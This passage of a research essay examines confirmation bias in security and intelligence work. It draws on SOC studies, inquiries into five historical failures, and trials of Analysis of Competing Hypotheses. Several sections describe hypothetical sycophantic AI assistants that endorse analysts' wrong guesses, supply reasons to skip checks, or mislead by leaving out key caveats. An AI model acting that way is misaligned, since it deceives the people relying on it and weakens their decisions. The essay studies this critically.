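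The posters described gains in efficiency but complained about unreliable answers and the time needed to verify them. They mostly described models as supporting an analyst's decision, and rarely as handling an incident from start to finish. Similarly, earlier research reviewed in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) found that practitioners see AI as an addition to human work.

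### Why mistaken agreement is hard to observe

An analyst can report an error only if she notices it. If the assistant invents a web address or flags a nightly backup as data theft, she may discover the problem and mention it in an interview. But if it agrees with her wrong guess and she closes the alert, the conversation seems to have gone well, and she might even remember it as a time the assistant was useful.

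The invented example of the agreeable assistant shows how misleading such memories could be. The analyst thought 300 attacks were harmless, and the assistant disagreed with her on 120 of them. If she investigated every disagreement, she could tell an interviewer about 120 attacks the assistant had helped her find, but she would not know about the other 180 unless something else exposed them.

Interviews are better at revealing habits and pressures, such as who skips a check and why, but Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that people may exaggerate how carefully they verify a model's output. Forum posts are less influenced by what an employer or interviewer expects, but Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were. Forum complaints also usually start with an error that somebody noticed.

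Logs do not depend on memory, and they can record that an analyst suggested travel, that the assistant first objected and that it gave way when she repeated herself. But a high rate of agreement would not be enough to show that an assistant is sycophantic. The agreeable assistant in the example agrees with its analyst on about 84 per cent of alerts. An honest assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time would agree equally often with an analyst who is right 93 per cent of the time, provided their mistakes were unrelated. To distinguish the two assistants, researchers would need to know which alerts were really attacks.

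Logs also omit what happens outside the conversation with the assistant. An analyst might change her mind after phoning an employee's manager, but the log would show only that she stopped arguing with the assistant. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, plans to follow the eSentire study with two years of data and to compare the logs with analysts' own accounts, which could reveal differences between what analysts remember and what they did. To find mistaken agreement, someone would also have to reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts without seeing the original verdict.

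### Intelligence and defence

In December 2025, the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models, beginning with Google's Gemini for Government. The launch does not show how many staff use the models to write threat assessments, or whether they tell a model their preferred conclusion first.

The SOC studies apply only partly to intelligence analysis. A triage analyst can close an alert correctly without being able to explain the decision, but an intelligence analyst has to set out the reasoning in writing. Colleagues can then check it for weak arguments, but an assistant also has more opportunity to introduce them, especially if the analyst has already reached a conclusion and asks for help drafting the case for it.

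Editing the assistant's draft could also matter more in intelligence analysis. On 26 of the 108 tickets in the university SOC, the analyst deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. Local knowledge may have justified this, and each change affected only how the SOC handled one alert. If an analyst removed a similar doubt from a threat assessment, a commander or minister might mistake the analyst's own confidence for the strength of the evidence.

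## Past failures in which a favoured hypothesis survived contrary evidence

A SOC rarely reopens an alert that an analyst has closed, but governments and companies do investigate cases that end badly. Their inquiries can show which hypothesis people favoured, what evidence they had against it and how they explained that evidence away.

Of the five cases below, the October 1973 attack on Israel and the 2023 compromise of the software company 3CX were missed attacks. In the Iraq case of 2002 and the Illinois case of 2011, officials reported threats that did not exist. In the fifth, attackers planted clues in the malware they used against the 2018 Winter Olympics so that investigators would blame somebody else. None of the five cases involved an AI assistant.

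### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur. Until early that morning, Israel's military and political leaders did not expect a full-scale war. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, blamed this mainly on "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its air force, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only alongside Egypt.

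In the days before the war, military intelligence received numerous warnings, and Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered along the front lines in unprecedented numbers. The analysts decided the Syrians were there for defence and the Egyptians were holding an exercise. The exercise explanation was plausible because Egypt had held similar ones before, but those were a poor guide to a deployment larger than any of them.

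The conception also limited what the analysts found out. The Director of Military Intelligence, Major-General Eliyahu Ze'ira, did not use other ways of gathering information that might have filled important gaps. By Friday 5 October his branch was less sure, but it still called the probability of war "low" or even "lower than low". Ze'ira did not give warning until about 4.30 on Saturday morning, and he expected the attack at 6 p.m., four hours later than it came.

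Few people were in a position to challenge him. His branch was the only body in Israel that assessed intelligence, so the Chief of Staff, the ministers and the Prime Minister all received the same judgement and had no other to compare it with. (Military intelligence later set up a devil's-advocate unit, though Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023.)

The commission said that Ze'ira and his head of research, Brigadier-General Arye Shalev, should lose their posts. Shalev testified that he had been willing to reconsider the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his assessments never departed from it.

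Some of the failures were outside intelligence analysis. Ze'ira had promised that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and the army relied on this so heavily that it had no detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts with its regular forces alone. The commission believed that the Chief of Staff, Lieutenant-General David Elazar, should have recommended a large call-up by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear, and it recommended his removal too.

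It did not fault the Defence Minister, Moshe Dayan, for following his generals' advice. Many Israelis were unconvinced and, according to JTA's *Behind the Headlines*, a news agency commentary on the final report, were still asking whether Dayan and the Prime Minister, Golda Meir, had held a mistaken conception of their own.

### Iraq's weapons and the surprise of 1991

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, a search team called the Iraq Survey Group found no significant stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme since 1991. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the US President, traces how the agencies reached their conclusions.

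The agencies had made the opposite mistake before. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large hidden programme that had come much closer to producing one. They later learned that they had also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons. In 2002, analysts worried that they might face another surprise like the one in 1991.

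Iraq had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for its old stocks, so the commission thought it reasonable to suspect that it still had some. It criticised analysts for letting that suspicion harden until they in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. They had learned that Iraq was good at hiding things, so they treated a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

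#### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement rested mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy, which the agencies learned about in March 2001. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be for rockets.

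The evidence for rockets was strong. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in Iraq's 81-millimetre Nasser rocket, which Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy published the rocket's measurements in August 2001. The tubes could work in a centrifuge, but so poorly that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 machines, more than any country with a secret weapons programme had run.

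The CIA grew more confident when the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, said the tubes would make poor rocket casings. This looked like independent expert support, but the centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser, which would have settled the question.

In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied the Nasser. The agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

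Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a cover story. Iraq would probably have said the same whether or not it was true, so the statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not have changed anyone's mind. Some analysts counted it as evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. The commission described the result as a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

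The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau both disagreed with the CIA about the tubes in the 2002 estimate. The State Department's analysts also rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy accepted it on weaker evidence, including reports of a uranium deal with Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. Its analyst denied any political pressure but told the commission that the department had not wanted to contradict the conclusion before the war.

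#### A single source and more satellite pictures

Most of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories that did not exist. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said. CIA analysts gave him too much weight because his story fitted what they already believed. When serious doubts about him emerged, nobody told Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, before he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations.

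The commission also found that repeated reports on a subject in the President's daily briefings seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source. An analyst who counts an assistant's second agreement as new evidence makes the same mistake.

The analysis of Iraq's chemical weapons shows how intelligence collection can create the pattern that analysts expect. Between 2001 and 2002, the US more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, so they took the extra activity in the images as a sign that Iraq was doing more at the sites.

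The WMD Commission concluded in its covering letter that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis and a failure to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions.

### A burnt-out water pump in Illinois

In November 2011, a pump failed at Curran-Gardner, a small public water district near Springfield, Illinois. The district's control system logs showed a connection from a Russian internet address that June. A state intelligence centre reported that hackers had broken into the system and caused the failure, and the press covered it as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

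The logs contained two reasons for doubt. The connection had come five months before the pump failed, and it had used the account of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. Mimlitz was on holiday in Russia when the district asked him to look at some data, so he logged in from there.

Anyone investigating the failure could have checked the theory by calling him, but nobody did before the report went out. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security then examined the logs and spoke to him. Within about two weeks of the first report, they announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

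In 2012, a US Senate subcommittee investigating state intelligence centres criticised the original report and the Department of Homeland Security, whose intelligence officials had repeated the story as fact in a briefing. Like the employee from Leeds in the earlier example, Mimlitz may have been travelling. The Illinois investigators started with the hypothesis of an attack, and the unusual location seemed to confirm it.

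### Planted clues in Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, a cyberattack disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the time of the opening ceremony. Wi-Fi and display screens failed, and visitors could not print their tickets. Security companies compared the malware, which they called Olympic Destroyer, with programs they had seen before.

Researchers found evidence pointing to several different suspects. Intezer, an Israeli company, reported that the malware shared code with the tools of two Chinese groups. Talos, the research team of the technology company Cisco, pointed out that one of those matches might mean little, because the tool was based on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download. Talos also listed similarities to NotPetya, a destructive attack of 2017, and to the work of Lazarus, a hacking group widely linked to North Korea.

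The evidence against Lazarus soon seemed much stronger. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, by researchers at the security company Kaspersky, describes an exact match in the "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a finished program. The header lists the tools that built the program and can be used to identify its makers. The one in the malware's file-erasing component was identical to one from Lazarus and matched no other file known to Kaspersky.

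A calculation with invented numbers shows how the possibility of forgery weakens such a match as evidence. Suppose an investigator is initially 10 per cent sure that Lazarus carried out an attack. The fingerprint appears in half of Lazarus's attacks but, by chance, in only one in 10,000 attacks by anyone else. Finding it gives a likelihood ratio of 5,000 and makes the investigator 99.8 per cent sure. If 2 per cent of other attackers would copy the fingerprint to frame Lazarus, the ratio falls to about 25 and the investigator should be only 73 per cent sure. The chance of forgery limits the strength of the evidence, however close the match.

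Other details did not fit Lazarus. The group normally protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters and kept them out of the program, whereas Olympic Destroyer contained its own password, "123". North Korea also had little reason to attack a ceremony that its leader's sister was attending.

Some Kaspersky researchers therefore checked whether the header matched the program that contained it. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces, according to a technical follow-up on Securelist. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus program. The researchers also found another copy of the malware with a genuine header, apparently built in a hurry after the attack had started.

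Analysts who rejected the wrong attribution still did not know the right one. Talos declined to name a culprit, and so did Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), which raised the possibility of a false flag five days after the ceremony. Kaspersky saw some signs of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but also considered that somebody might be framing it.

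In October 2020, a US grand jury charged six members of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). The indictment links the attack to Russia's punishment for doping, which included a ban on its athletes competing under the Russian flag. SecureWorld quotes John Demers, a US official, as saying that the attackers took steps to blame North Korea. No court has tried these allegations, but they fit the forged header.

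### A week of alerts about 3CX

3CX sells telephone software to businesses. On 22 March 2023, some of its customers reported that the security software SentinelOne was flagging the 3CX desktop app as malicious. Several wondered whether the alerts were false positives, and 3CX initially treated them as such.

The explanation was plausible because security products do sometimes flag harmless software, and the app had come from 3CX with a valid digital signature. The company also said it had checked the app on VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, and found nothing.

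On 29 March, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the app was connecting to attackers' servers. The attackers had broken into 3CX and added malicious code to the app before the company signed it. A genuine app and a tampered one would both have a valid signature, so the signature was as uninformative as the correct password in the Portugal case. The clean scan was only slightly better evidence, since antivirus products often miss new malware. The behaviour that triggered the alerts was more diagnostic, and 3CX, SentinelOne or any customer with a capable security team could have examined it.

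Mandiant, a security company that 3CX hired to investigate, traced the break-in to an employee who had installed a trading program that attackers had tampered with, and linked the attackers to North Korea. Its published findings explain how the attackers got in, but not why the early alerts did not lead to a fuller investigation.

### A thought experiment with an agreeable assistant

Nobody can know what would have changed if the people in each case had had an assistant that could read their files and tended to endorse whatever they proposed. But the records show where its agreement might have mattered and where the failure had another cause.

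| Case | Step at which agreement could have made matters worse | Step at which it would have made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | Deciding that the build-up was an exercise and needed no further checks | Planning the army's defence around a promise of early warning |
| Iraq, 2002 | Refusing to obtain the Medusa specifications | Accepting Curveball as a source without being able to question him |
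| Illinois, 2011 | Drafting a report that blamed the June login for the pump's failure | Circulating the report as fact before anyone rang the contractor |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | Deciding whether the Rich header needed checking | Identifying the real attackers from malware alone |
| 3CX, 2023 | Deciding that the alerts were probably false positives | Preventing the break-in, which came before the alerts |

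The refusal to look up the Medusa is the clearest example. The officer who suggested looking it up had identified the right check, and it would have taken little effort. An agreeable assistant could have given the centrifuge analysts a well-written reason to skip it. They would then have lost a good chance to correct their mistake, because an honest assistant with access to the Department of Energy's 2001 reports could have told them that the tubes matched the Nasser exactly.

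The same assistant would also have agreed with the Department of Energy's analysts about rockets, so it might have made both sides more certain without helping to resolve the dispute. In Batista and Griffiths's model, simulated analysts similarly moved towards opposite conclusions about the same login.

In Illinois, the danger would have been a false premise in the request. An official who asked for a report on "the Russian intrusion that destroyed the pump" would have already assumed the conclusion, and a sycophantic assistant might have written the report without mentioning the five-month gap. Even an honest assistant could not have learned from the logs that Mimlitz was on holiday, but it could have suggested calling him.

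If a customer had asked an AI assistant whether the 3CX alert was "just another false positive", the assistant could have cited the valid signature and the clean scan as evidence that it was. Both details would have been accurate, but the assistant would have misled the customer by leaving out that a tampered update could pass both checks.

The effect on Ze'ira is harder to judge. The commission described him as very self-confident and inclined to make unqualified decisions. He may already have been so certain that an assistant's agreement would have changed nothing. Its agreement could have mattered more on 5 October, when his branch was becoming less confident and somebody might have asked whether the exercise theory still held.

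In the Curveball case, an agreeable assistant could have done some harm, although the main fault lay in the sourcing. If an analyst had asked how much reporting supported the claim about mobile laboratories, the assistant might have cited almost 100 reports without saying that they all came from one man. It would not have affected the foreign intelligence service's refusal to let the Americans question him, or senior officials' failure to pass on their doubts.

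### Testing the popular diagnosis

The inquiries partly support the view that these people failed because they clung to a theory and ignored the evidence against it. But the way societies choose which failures to investigate, and how they investigate them, makes the pattern look more reliable than it is.

An investigator who knows the outcome can easily pick out the evidence that pointed to it, but beforehand that evidence was mixed with reports that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. The WMD Commission called hindsight "an occupational hazard" for such inquiries. According to JTA's *Second Agranat Committee Report Cautions Against Too Much Criticism of Army Intelligence*, the Israeli inquiry warned that too much emphasis on its criticisms would distort the picture, because most servicemen had done their jobs well in the period before the war.

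Kaspersky's accounts of Olympic Destroyer show how hard it can be to establish what people believed at the time. In its technical follow-up, Kaspersky describes the match with Lazarus as "too good to be true" and says it felt like a false flag from the beginning. But Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* reports that researchers reached a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible, then reconsidered it after their investigation in South Korea. Different members of the team may have had different views, but someone who read only the technical follow-up would think that nobody had been fooled.

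Selection is a more serious problem, because governments seldom set up commissions to study assessments that turned out well. Suppose analysts set aside some contrary evidence in 100 assessments and are right in 90 of them. Investigators who examine only the ten failures will find ignored evidence every time, and it will look like the cause. To learn whether ignoring it did harm, they would also need to know how often analysts were wrong when they changed their minds because of similar evidence.

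An inquiry into a surprise attack will nearly always find a favoured hypothesis and some evidence against it, whether or not the analysts were careless. An attack is a surprise only if its victims expected something else, and preparing a large attack usually leaves traces.

The Iraq inquiry also found a partial success. The agencies correctly judged that Iraq was deploying missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed, though they got many of the details wrong. They were just as suspicious of Iraq on this question, but the commission suggested that they did better because technical systems outside the country could observe missiles, whereas weapons stockpiles and intentions were much harder to see.

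Some of the errors were also reasonable. Saddam Hussein had ordered the destruction of his undeclared weapons in 1991, but he kept it so quiet that perhaps only six or seven senior officials knew he had abandoned his programmes. He also wanted Iran to think he still had such weapons. His own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had none. The commission thought that more imaginative analysis would probably still not have reached the right answer. But in 12 years the agencies had not produced a single paper considering whether he might have destroyed his stocks. Confirmation bias may therefore explain the agencies' certainty better than it explains their error.

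The most convincing criticisms concern checks that were easy, available at the time and clearly relevant before anyone knew the answer. These included obtaining the Medusa specifications, phoning Mimlitz and reading the Niger documents closely. The State Department's analysts raised serious doubts about the Niger documents in October 2002, but the CIA took months to examine them properly. When United Nations nuclear inspectors received copies, they quickly recognised them as forgeries. One document gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, although it was a Friday.

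### Missed attacks and false attributions

Doubting the favoured hypothesis would have helped in all five cases, but that hypothesis was reassuring in Israel and at 3CX and alarming in Iraq and Illinois. An organisation that responds to a failure by becoming more suspicious, or less so, may therefore only replace one kind of error with the other.

Iraq is the best example of a favoured hypothesis surviving contrary evidence. After 1991, analysts learned to distrust signs that Iraq was harmless. That distrust would have been useful before the Gulf War, but it contributed to the mistaken judgement in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Staff in security operations centres can learn the opposite lesson, becoming sceptical of alerts after seeing hundreds of false positives. They are usually right, but their scepticism makes an attack like the one on 3CX easier to miss.

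Suspicion of deception has the same weakness. Kaspersky's researchers rejected an apparently perfect match because they thought someone had planted it, and US analysts dismissed the rocket explanation because they thought Iraq had invented it. Unlike the analysts, the researchers looked for evidence that could have proved them wrong. If the header had matched the program's code, the case against Lazarus would have been stronger. The CIA could have used the Medusa specifications for a similar test but declined to.

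A sycophantic assistant could encourage either habit. It can find reasons to believe a clue that the analyst trusts, or reasons why almost any clue might be fake if she suspects a false flag. If she does suspect one, a real Lazarus attack would be difficult to attribute, because every sign of Lazarus would count as evidence that someone was framing the group.

The decisions also differ in how much certainty they require. As with the login alert, acting early can be justified if a missed attack would do more harm than a false alarm, so a country can call up some reserves while still thinking war is unlikely. The Agranat Commission applied this reasoning to Elazar and concluded that he should have acted even without knowing what Egypt and Syria intended. Similarly, a 3CX customer could have disconnected the affected computers while still thinking the alert was probably false.

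Naming an attacker usually requires stronger evidence, since a false accusation can lead to retaliation against the wrong country. Talos and Recorded Future could leave the question open because the organisers could repair their systems without knowing who was responsible. But an analyst with an open alert may have to act before settling on an explanation.

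## Do analysts show confirmation bias, and does Analysis of Competing Hypotheses reduce it?

Inquiries into past failures cannot show how often analysts hold on to a favoured hypothesis in everyday work. Experiments are more informative, because researchers can give everyone the same evidence and vary what people believe beforehand. Professionals do let a story or an early belief affect what they find and how much weight they give it, but in some tests most weighed both sides. Trials of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the best-known remedy, have found little evidence that it makes conclusions more accurate.

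### Examiners and attackers

In *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, Sunde and Dror (2021) gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same file of material from a work computer and told them that confidential information had leaked. One group also read that the suspect had confessed, another read that the suspect had sided with the workers in a pay dispute, and a third read a story that pointed to innocence. A control group read nothing extra.

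The researchers counted how many of 11 chosen traces, such as emails and chats, each examiner reported. Nobody found all 11, and two-thirds found between five and eight, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. Examiners who expected innocence found the fewest. Those who read about the pay dispute found significantly more, but those who read about the confession found about as many as the control group.

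The stories affected the search, but not in proportion to how strongly they suggested guilt. Mild suspicion seems to have made examiners search more thoroughly, which is not a problem. The effect of a story suggesting innocence is more worrying for a SOC, because an analyst who expects a harmless login may stop looking too soon. Examiners who had read the same story also disagreed with one another. The highest agreement score for any group was 0.51, and researchers treat anything below 0.667 on this measure as inadequate.

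People who attack networks for a living can misjudge evidence too. In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues asked 33 skilled attackers to steal files from a simulated company network. Two recently updated servers had weaknesses, one in software that suited the server and the other in software so old or out of place that it should have looked suspicious. Each attacker did the exercise twice, once with decoy files on the suspicious server and once without. The decoys raised the median number of interactions with that server from 40 to 104.

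Bhat and colleagues attribute this to neglect of base rates, since most of the 23 attackers who later answered a survey knew that such software was rare. But an attacker loses little by trying an unlikely weakness, and the decoys gave them more to look at. The decoys did not reduce the share of real files that the attackers stole. Bhat and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Gutzwiller and others that found extensive evidence of confirmation bias among 139 professionals who simulate attacks.

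*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the experiment closest to intelligence work, in which Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) asked pairs of army intelligence analysts which of three routes an enemy would take. The analysts then received three batches of 15 reports. Each batch contained three reports supporting each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral ones. This gave the analysts little reason to become more confident, but their confidence tended to rise anyway. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight, and sometimes dismissed them as deception, as the CIA did with Iraq's explanation of its aluminium tubes.

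### Analysts who weighed both sides

In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues argue that this description of analysts is too harsh. They cite a 2019 survey in which Dhami and Careless asked 113 analysts how often they used particular working methods. Trainers and managers had already classed each method as deliberative or intuitive. The analysts reported using deliberative methods more often at three of the six stages of their work, and both kinds equally at the other three.

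The survey is weak evidence against confirmation bias because people may not know how they reach conclusions. Analysts also reported no preference for deliberative methods when obtaining data and interpreting results, the stages where a favoured hypothesis could do the most harm.

A second test involved 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Each person compared two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence, in tasks designed so that their choice would show how they had reasoned. About 66 per cent chose as if they had weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis. Another 19 per cent seemed to use only supporting evidence, and 15 per cent only contrary evidence. On one of these tasks, 57 per cent of 161 British university students and staff gave the answer that supporting evidence alone would suggest.

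The Dutch analysts were also sensitive to the quality of the evidence. When the researchers changed how credible the items were, 83 per cent of those who had first chosen the expected hypothesis switched to the other one. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides switched, but only a third of those who looked just at contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, did. That last group had only nine people.

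These results are compatible with those from the army analysts. In the Dutch test, the researchers had already labelled each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and the analysts had no prior opinion to defend. The army analysts had already committed to a route and had to decide for themselves what each report meant. Analysts may therefore combine evidence fairly when it is already labelled, but show bias when they label it themselves after choosing a favourite hypothesis. A SOC analyst who has already guessed "travel" is closer to the army analysts' position.

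### The eight steps of ACH

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed ACH because he thought analysts too often chose a hypothesis for the evidence that supported it. The same evidence may support other hypotheses equally well, so he told analysts to look for evidence against each one. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, set out the method in eight steps:

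1. List the possible hypotheses. They should exclude one another and, preferably, cover every possibility.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a table with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows. Work across each row, rating the evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to separate the hypotheses.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least negative total is the most likely.
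6. Check whether the conclusion depends on how you read a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine them.

An analyst might consider three hypotheses for the login from Portugal: the employee is travelling, the employee is in Leeds using a VPN, or an intruder has the password. The table gives a rating for each item of evidence and, in brackets, an invented probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true.

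| Evidence | Travelling | VPN | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct password | +1 (100%) | +1 (100%) | +1 (100%) |
| Unfamiliar device | −1 (10%) | −1 (10%) | +2 (90%) |
| No trip in the calendar | −1 (30%) | +1 (90%) | +1 (90%) |
| Address belongs to a Portuguese home broadband provider | +2 (90%) | −2 (5%) | 0 (40%) |
| **ACH score** | **−2** | **−3** | **0** |

The analyst would remove the first row at step 4, because all three hypotheses predict a correct password. One attraction of the method is that rating a fact against every hypothesis exposes evidence that is not diagnostic.

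The intruder hypothesis has the best score. At step 6, the analyst might notice that this score depends heavily on the device. If the IT department had just issued that phone to the employee, the device's rating for an intruder might become −2 and its other two ratings zero. Travel would then lead with −1, against −2 for each alternative. At step 8, the analyst might write that a call from the employee's manager confirming the trip would support travel, and that a bulk download would support an intruder.

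### How the scores can disagree with Bayes' rule

The matrix has no place for base rates. Suppose that 78 per cent of alerts like this come from travellers, 20 per cent from VPN users and 2 per cent from intruders. If the items of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, the analyst can multiply each base rate by the probabilities in its column:

Travelling: 0.78 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.0211

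VPN: 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0009

Intruder: 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.0065

Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives a 74 per cent chance of travel, 3 per cent of a VPN and 23 per cent of an intruder. Bayes' rule therefore ranks travel first, while ACH ranks the intruder first on the same evidence.

This disagreement would not affect triage, because 23 per cent is well above the earlier escalation threshold of about 5 per cent. It could matter in a written assessment that called an intrusion the most likely explanation. If only one alert in 1,000 were an attack, the chance of an intruder would fall to about 1.4 per cent, so the analyst should close the alert, but the ACH scores would stay the same.

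The scores also show little about how strong the case is. If the analyst then finds the bulk download, which has a likelihood ratio of 50, the probability of an intruder rises from 23 to about 94 per cent. The intruder's rank in the matrix stays the same because it was already first.

Because ACH ignores supporting evidence, it can also favor a hypothesis that almost nothing supports. Mandel and colleagues give the example of one hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher because the evidence against it is weaker. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule of ignoring support comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but one piece of contrary evidence rarely refutes a claim about a particular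 event.

Small differences in scoring can also reverse the result. In another of their examples, three analysts agree that five items are mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A and three are more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. All of them give A a total of −5. The first analyst rates each item against B as −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, which produces a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, gives B a total of −3 and prefers B.

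### Small trials with mixed results

In 1999, Folker found that ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another. Cheikes and colleagues then tested it with 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants assessed three explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or another crewman had planted a device. They received 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round.

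People gave more weight to evidence for explanations they already believed. For example, they might rate evidence +2 if it supported an explanation they favoured, but rate similar evidence for a rival explanation +1. They rarely reversed the meaning of the evidence, and only 14 of 984 ratings of diagnostic evidence had the opposite sign to the researchers' own.

ACH seemed to reduce this bias only in people without experience as analysts. Among them, the correlation between earlier belief and later ratings was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups compared had only five and seven people. The control group also gave its ratings after reading everything, while the ACH group gave them along the way. Lehner and the same co-authors published the experiment again in 2008,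 so the two publications should count as one study.

*The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) examined how a group's makeup affects bias when all participants use an online version of ACH. Bias fell substantially among people who worked alone or in groups with varied views, but it grew in groups whose members started with similar views. Since everyone used ACH, the study cannot show whether the method helped. It does suggest that filling in an ACH matrix does little to prevent like-minded groups from becoming more biased, and an assistant that adopts the analyst's view could increase bias in a similar way.

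Later studies were larger but no more encouraging. Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. The study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it does not rule out a modest benefit.

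Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. The students could ask six of 24 questions, half of them likely to incriminate the suspect and half to clear the suspect. Some students had learned about ACH, and the rest had read general information about bias. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect. Because neither group showed confirmation bias, the experiment provides little evidence about whether ACH reduces it. Also, only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

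Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence more like that in intelligence reports. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, none recruited as analysts, whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check, with a verdict such as "likely", and claims from two informants of varying reliability. Before seeing the cases, participants said what probability they attached to each verdict and each level of reliability. The researchers used each person's own probabilities to calculate what that person should conclude.

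ACH did not bring people's conclusions closer to those calculations. Both groups were too cautious, staying closer to even odds than their own estimates justified. Each case also had a mirror image in which the same evidence pointed to the opposite hypothesis. Between the two versions, people using ACH changed their answers by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 in the control group, a borderline statistically significant difference.

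The matrix also gave weight to worthless evidence. When a participant thought an informant's claim was no better than a coin toss, the claim still shifted the ACH scores in its direction about a third as much as it would have if the participant had been certain it was true. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an earlier experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence. Making the duplication more obvious strengthened this tendency.

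The layout of the table may also matter. In the experiment with British students and staff, people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns. The usual ACH layout, which has them the other way round, did not have this effect. The task had only two hypotheses, and nobody has yet shown that swapping the rows and columns would help working analysts.

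### The trial with 50 analysts

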